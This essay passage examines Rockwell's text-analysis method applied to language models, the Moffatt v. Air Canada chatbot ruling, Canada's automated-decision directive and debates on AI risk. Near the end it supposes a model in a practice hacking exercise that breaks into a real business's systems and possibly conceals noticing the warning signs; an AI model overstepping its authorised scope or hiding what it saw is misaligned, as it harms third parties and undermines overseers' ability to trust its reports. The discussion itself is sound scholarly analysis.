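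Rockwell's 2024 account of Voyant does not discuss language models. The plans it describes are for an international consortium, accessibility, new software libraries and a version that could run from a memory key. How he would divide interpretation between a scholar and a model is therefore mostly an inference from *Hermeneutica*. The obvious extension is to treat the model's answer as another display, which the scholar would check against the passages. The scholar would also publish the steps and make the argument themselves.

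This extension works less well than it first appears, because Rockwell and Sinclair valued their tools partly for being unlike readers. They acknowledge that text analysis distorts a text, but its distortions differ from those of ordinary reading, so each can expose the other's mistakes. A language model has learned from what people have written, including about Hume, and may well share their mistakes. Rockwell and Sinclair also wanted displays that make a text strange enough to provoke thought, whereas a competent summary usually makes it more familiar. A scholar could ask a model for strange readings, but would have to remember to do it.

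### When the output already looks like an interpretation

David Berry, a digital humanist at the University of Sussex, has proposed a method that resembles the way Rockwell moves between counts, passages and arguments. *AI Sprints* (Berry 2025) describes an "AI sprint" as an intensive session of perhaps one to five days. The researcher chooses the question and the theoretical framework. The model produces "intermediate objects", such as summary tables, graphs and coded excerpts, which the researcher examines for patterns and absences before revising the prompt. Berry recommends asking for several alternative schemes, to avoid settling on one too early, and keeping a record of failed prompts. Rockwell and Sinclair did something similar in 2016, when they saved many intermediate versions of Hume's text and noted how they had made each one.

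Berry's main worry is "cognitive delegation", a form of cognitive offloading in which researchers hand over their interpretive judgement. In one of his examples, a researcher asks a model to find themes in interviews about insecure work, and it returns "job insecurity", "financial stress" and "work-life balance". These look sensible, but they may reflect management reports and self-help books in the training data, and they leave out the questions about capitalism and power that a critical sociologist would ask. Unlike faulty code, which usually fails visibly, a poor set of themes can go straight into an article. Berry calls the resulting misplaced trust a "competence effect" and considers it more of a problem than the ELIZA effect because plausible answers keep reinforcing it.

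Rockwell's method is most vulnerable when scholars use language models for interpretation. Voyant keeps data and interpretation apart without any effort by the scholar, because a bar chart is clearly not an essay on Hume. A model's output can already have the form of an interpretation, and Berry warns that the distance between data and interpretation may then collapse. Following Rockwell and Sinclair's advice to return to the text takes more discipline when the output is a well-written paragraph than when it is an obviously incomplete display.

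The evidence behind AI sprints is thin. It comes mainly from one program, a practice version of an Oxford admissions test, which Berry built through 67 prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and describes in *Co-Writing with an LLM* (2025). At around 1,000 lines, the model began to confuse versions and bring back features he had rejected. That limit is already dated, since it applied to a 2025 model and Berry expected developers to work on it. The warning about delegation remains more relevant, because more capable models make fewer visible mistakes and researchers therefore have fewer reminders to check.

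Berry also fears that a researcher working alone with a model will no longer be challenged by people who hold different views. This concern applies less to Rockwell's own practice, since he developed the Hume reading with Bradley and then with Sinclair. But he also recommends dialogue with chatbots, which are poor substitutes for co-authors when they agree too readily.

### Who makes the meaning

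Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* that "models make words, but people make meaning". Like Bender, they hold that a model has no intention to communicate. But they also draw on the critic Roland Barthes, who located a text's meaning in the reader's interpretation rather than the author's intention. On this view, scholars can study a model's output to learn about the cultures behind it without supposing that the model knows anything.

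In his 2016 account, Rockwell also holds that people do the interpreting. *LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool that applies this view to language models by helping people interpret their outputs, and it cites Voyant as part of the tradition behind the tool. A user can annotate the outputs of two models side by side and inspect the token probabilities. A scholar comparing two outputs about Philo's reversal could see where a model wrote "ironic" but gave "sincere" nearly the same probability.

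The slogan leaves open how much of the work a model may do. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich say in *Large language models for history, philosophy, and sociology of science* that models capture "meaning-relevant associations" from how people use words, which is more than producing words. Suppose a model labels every sceptical speech in 5,000 eighteenth-century books, most of which nobody on the project will read. People still define "sceptical" and check a sample, but the model's labels determine the pattern they interpret. Tolonen (2026), writing about computational research on Hume and the literary canon, says the aim is to relocate interpretation, not automate it. In this example, interpretation has moved into the definition and the checking, so a scholar who neglects those steps has delegated some of the interpretation along with the counting.

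Klein and colleagues' discussion of training data poses a harder problem for Rockwell. A Voyant user chooses the corpus and can compare it with a printed edition, but AI developers rarely disclose all of their models' training data. Klein and colleagues suggest asking first whether a small model trained on carefully chosen sources might work better. Ted Underwood and collaborators, for example, are training one only on English writing from the nineteenth century. A similar model trained only on texts from before 1779 could not repeat commentary on Philo's reversal, because its training data would contain none, but it might also be much worse at interpreting texts.

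Miguel Escobar Varela, another speaker at DADH 2026, argues that openly available models fine-tuned for narrow tasks are more transparent and reproducible than commercial ones. He admits that preparing the data is often slow. Few humanists have the time or skill to do it. Voyant, by contrast, needs no installation, has an interface in 13 languages, and had more than 200,000 users on its main server in a year. Rockwell promotes Voyant as a way to avoid depending on commercial tools, and a method that required a subscription to a leading language model would bring that dependence back.

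## Responsibility, care and the humanist's part in judging AI

Scholars who publish a language model's reading of Hume are responsible for words they did not write. Rockwell approaches this problem in the abstract of his talk "Responsible AI and the Digital Humanities", which begins with Jake Moffatt's dispute over two plane tickets. Moffatt had followed bad advice from an Air Canada chatbot, and Rockwell asks who was responsible for the chatbot.

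### The Air Canada case

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and was still emailing the airline in February 2023, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The two sides could not agree on a refund.

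Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this a remarkable submission. He wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which is his paraphrase and not the airline's wording.

Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. It owed Moffatt a duty of care, it carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. On 14 February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The damages seem to be $20 too low. The two tickets cost $1,640.36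 by Rivers's own figures, not the $1,630.36 he used, and a second ten-dollar slip, in the reduced price of the outward flight, also favours the airline.)

Rockwell writes in his abstract that Moffatt took the airline to small claims court in 2022. The flights were in 2022, but the case file dates from 2023. The case went to a tribunal, which handles small claims but is not a court.

The decision is a modest precedent for AI. The law firm Lenczner Slaght notes that the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who designed it. The chatbot gave its advice nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have worked nothing like a language model. Rivers did not need to know how it worked, because he held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

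### Cause, liability and blame

"Who was responsible?" can be a question about causes. The chatbot's reply helped cause Moffatt's loss, as did the work of whoever wrote or configured the chatbot and the failure of anyone at the airline to compare the reply with the policy page. A program can be causally responsible for a loss without understanding anything, just as a storm can.

The tribunal held Air Canada legally responsible, meaning that the airline had to pay or otherwise answer under the law. It did not decide who was morally responsible, meaning who deserved blame or owed Moffatt an apology. Moral responsibility usually requires someone who can understand the reasons against an action and act on them. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023), which draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, argues that people have handed grave responsibilities to algorithms that are incapable of responsibility.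 An article on AIhub adds that calling a system a moral agent, when it merely runs without supervision, lets people deflect responsibility from themselves. Air Canada's defence would have deflected responsibility in much the same way.

These distinctions matter when, for example, a scholar publishes a quotation that a language model invented and attributed to Hume. To establish the cause, other people need a record of the model, its version and the prompt. Legal liability would depend on matters such as copyright, defamation and the publisher's contract. The Moffatt ruling does not easily apply here, because the airline's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with a customer. Moral responsibility lies with the scholar, who chose to publish the quotation and could have looked it up.

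Part of Rivers's reasoning does carry over. He asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, even though the correct bereavement policy was one click away. By the same reasoning, a warning that AI output may contain errors does not excuse an unchecked quotation. This standard is stricter than Rockwell's own practice in 2023, when he labelled an AI's description of Socrates but cited no passage to support it. In his abstract, Rockwell promises conclusions about how digital humanists can use AI responsibly but does not state them. He has also addressed working scholars on AI ethics in a 2025 chapter with Hegde, which appeared in a companion to digital humanities in practice.

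### Responsible AI in Canada's government

Responsible AI is an approach to AI ethics that assigns duties such as transparency and accountability to those who build and deploy systems. Rockwell's talk uses the Canadian government as an example of how to apply it. The simplest form is advice to staff, such as the government's *Generative AI in your daily work*, which tells public servants to take responsibility for what they prepare with generative AI and not to use it for fact-checking.

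The rules are more demanding when a system helps to make a decision about somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a senior official responsible for each such system. That official must set up tests for bias before launch, and afterwards must monitor the results and give people any available means of challenging a decision. Other duties, such as notifying people and explaining decisions to them, vary with how much harm the system could do.

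The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire that departments use to estimate the harm. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80% on the second group takes 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels. Under the 2023 text, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, while a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

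A system with 90 risk points, for example, has 53% of the maximum and falls in Level III. If the department also scores 62 on risk reduction, the 90 points are reduced to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. So good answers about consultation, privacy and data quality can remove the requirement for a human decision. That may be reasonable if the measures work, but the department fills in the form about its own project.

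The directive Rockwell uses as his example also covers neither the case he starts from nor the scholars he is advising. Air Canada is not a federal department, so the directive could not have helped Moffatt. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive excludes research, along with chatbots that direct people to government websites. It therefore might not help someone misled in the same way by a federal chatbot that only described a policy and linked to it.

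### From archives to training data

Rockwell had doubts about this approach before he gave the talk. In the abstract of a 2021 Linnaeus University webinar, *The Ethics of Datafication and AI*, he says that everyone wants AI to be responsible and trustworthy, and that the difficulty is getting "beyond principles and check lists". He proposes looking at the data developers use to train AI, especially to avoid bias. He argues that humanists can help because they have long been concerned with datafication, here meaning turning the cultural record into data, and have developed practices for curating that record.

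Suppose a library digitizes a city's old newspapers and decides to scan the main English-language daily but not the immigrant press. Software misreads worn type, and a cataloguer carries over subject headings from the 1950s. A historian who uses the archive learns to ask about all this, but a developer who adds it to a training set may not, and the omissions then pass into every model trained on it. Rockwell probably has something like this in mind when he writes that digital archives "can have cascading impact".

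*Bias in Big Data, Machine Learning and AI* also argues that digital humanists can make a significant contribution, and the 2023 article emphasizes open documentation and systems that people can explain. The government's checklist gives Rockwell some support, since its questions about data account for up to 55 of the 169 risk points, more than any other area, including the system's effects on people.

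Curators know how to ask where a collection came from and what is missing, and these are good questions about training data. But they developed their methods for collections that people could examine, and a large language model's training data is far too big for anyone to read, even if the developer discloses it. No archive records which answers a company rewarded in later training. A curator may notice that the immigrant press is missing, but it takes experiments to find out whether this changes what the model writes, so the humanist needs the skills to run them or a colleague who can.

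### What care and repair means

The 2021 abstract ends with a call for "an ethic of care and repair" for digital archives. Rockwell has since used the phrase more widely. His July 2025 keynote in Paris, at a conference whose programme Sorbonne Université published, was titled "Care and Repair for Responsibility Practices in Artificial Intelligence". He also gave a keynote at DADH 2026, held in Taiwan on 31 October and 1 November. The conference's call for papers, *邊界的重探* (roughly, "Re-exploring Boundaries"), included responsibility among its themes. In his abstract for the keynote, Rockwell urges humanists to bring "our practices of care and repair to the challenges ahead".

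None of these short texts defines the phrase, but together they suggest it means maintaining and mending. Humanists know this work from looking after texts and archives, and Rockwell wants them to bring it to AI. Its scope has grown from archives in 2021 to the ways people take responsibility for AI in 2025, and then to whatever problems AI brings.

Other scholars use similar language. *Geographies of Responsibility, Care and Repair in Digital Worlds of AI* (McLean, Reid and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of articles by geographers on the subject. The best-known definition of care comes from the political theorist Joan Tronto, whom Parikka quotes in *A Care Worthy of Its Time* (2019). For Tronto, care includes "everything that we do to maintain, continue and repair our 'world'" so that people can live in it as well as possible. Rockwell's abstracts do not mention Tronto, and the shared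 word "repair" is not enough to show that he relies on her. Her definition is still useful here, although it is broad enough to include physical repairs to buildings.

### Whether care adds anything to rules

Air Canada's conduct suggests what accountability can miss. When Moffatt complained, a representative noted the error so that the airline could update the chatbot, but Moffatt got no refund. A year later the tribunal ordered the payment but gave no order about the chatbot. Care in Tronto's sense would involve attending to both the system and the person, and ideally somebody would have compared the chatbot's answers with the policy page before a grieving customer relied on them.

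A sceptic could reply that good rules already require this maintenance. The federal directive makes departments monitor results on a schedule and update their assessments when a system changes. The objection is fair, and it leaves care with a smaller role than Rockwell's language suggests.

Care can draw attention to work that no rule has assigned to anyone. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, identifies four common barriers to acting responsibly, one of which is treating AI as a supply chain of separate modules. One team can build a sound chatbot and another can write a clear policy page while nobody compares the two. A person who feels responsible for the whole service is more likely to notice if they conflict. But care does not determine how much Air Canada owed, and it would not have given Moffatt a way to collect.

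### Who can do the repairs

Another of Ruster's barriers is a lack of power to act, which is a serious problem for Rockwell's proposal. A historian who finds that a commercial model garbles Indigenous place names can report the fault, but only the company can retrain the model, and it may decide the repair isn't worth the cost. Parikka asks why anyone would want to care for infrastructure that global corporations have installed. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, warns that exposing bias can turn into a bug-fixing service for the industry unless critics also confront the profits behind it.

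Mühlhoff's warning is fair, but someone whose loan application is rejected by a biased system still benefits if the bug is fixed. The warning counts more against a humanities that does nothing but fix bugs. It is also a reason to start with what humanists control. They can correct archives and document the gaps in them, maintain tools such as Voyant, adapt openly available models, and retract their own mistakes.

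Humanists can sometimes judge systems they do not control. Under the 2023 directive, a department must consult at least one expert about a Level II or III system and at least two about a Level IV system, unless it publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It may choose qualified university faculty, so a humanist with the right knowledge could do this work. The department must publish the review or a summary of it, but the humanist could not make the department change anything.

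Care can also be a reason to refuse AI. In *Rewiring Digital Humanities through an Ethics of Ecological Care*, Vrikki and Tavmen (2025) use it to challenge their field's dependence on digital infrastructure that damages the environment. Someone could refuse to use AI for that reason, as Bender partly does. Rockwell therefore needs a further argument that humanists will do more good by working with AI than by refusing it.

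### Which risks come first

According to Amii's transcript of the 2023 interview with Fyshe, Rockwell was concerned that models reflect the biases in their training data and that organizations deploy them without transparency. These problems concerned him more than the alignment of superintelligence (getting an AI far more capable than people to pursue the goals people intend), which he tended not to see as the ethical problem of the moment. He worried particularly about uses "out of sight", such as a bank or government office using the technology to decide someone's credit score. He also agreed with Fyshe that chatbots could mislead people. He said Cambridge Analytica had tried to target advertisements at individuals, and that somebody could now target a whole dialogue, which would be more persuasive.

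In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of more than 400 AI systems that 42 federal institutions were exploring, developing or using, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The government uses AI for the kind of work that worried Rockwell. The Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) mentions AI being used to look for possible misuse of old-age benefits and for fraud in applications for temporary residence. Applicants cannot learn from a register why a system flagged them, and this one does not cover banks.

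In his abstract for the DADH conference, Rockwell gives a different list of concerns. He writes that humanists are concerned about the safety of frontier (the most capable) models, "given the number of recent hacking events", and about handing research and writing to AI. He seems to take these concerns seriously, since he says he will outline some of the dangers. He does not rank them or say that he has changed his mind about superintelligence.

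Rockwell does not specify the hacking events either, but a hypothetical case can test his earlier ranking. Suppose a developer asks a model to attack a practice network, and the model breaks into a business's computers because it ignores signs that they are real.

The model would not need to be superintelligent to do this, and its misalignment would be an immediate problem for the business. So the contrast Rockwell drew in 2023 between immediate problems and alignment does not always hold.

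People who put alignment first can also object to the idea of repair. Moffatt got most of the money back, and a bank can correct a credit score, but if people lost control of a very capable AI, there might be nobody able to repair the damage. On this view, prevention has to come first. The directive also distinguishes harms by how reversible they are, reserving Level IV for decisions whose effects are often "irreversible and perpetual". AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes the preventive approach, calling for safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation, including continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

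McLean's *Responsibility, care and repair in/of AI* (2024) criticizes a Center for AI Safety statement on the risk of human extinction for pointing to future threats without identifying its backers' responsibility for the social and environmental harm that digital technologies already cause. That may be a good criticism of the backers' priorities, but it does not show that the future risk is small. Rockwell's case for putting alignment second had a similar weakness, because it depended partly on his belief that general AI was not close. His other reason, that biased and hidden systems are already affecting people, is still sound, but it only justifies working on those systems now, not ranking alignment below them.

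In February 2025 CIFAR appointed Rockwell to the research council that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute's programme at CIFAR. The programme studies the risks of advanced AI (Brooks, 2025, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*). Most of the other council members work in computer science, law, policy or research management, and Rockwell is the only one whom the announcement places in a philosophy department. CIFAR says that the programme addresses both short- and long-term risks. Its first guide to priorities was the international scientific report on advanced AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (CIFAR, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*).

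The position carries limited power. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the programme awarded $2.4 million in 2025. The institute funds research and informs policy but has no regulatory authority, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Rockwell's seat is also not evidence of how he now ranks the risks, since he could have joined to argue for more attention to bias.

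A humanist on such a council could still offer interpretations that engineers may overlook. In the hypothetical break-in, the developer might report that its model had disregarded the signs, but that would partly be an interpretation of what the model wrote and did. Another reader of the same record might conclude that the model never noticed the signs, or noticed them and did not mention them, and each reading would call for a different fix. Rockwell does not make this argument, but it fits the practice in *Hermeneutica* of going back to the passages. Here, that would mean giving outside readers the full transcript.
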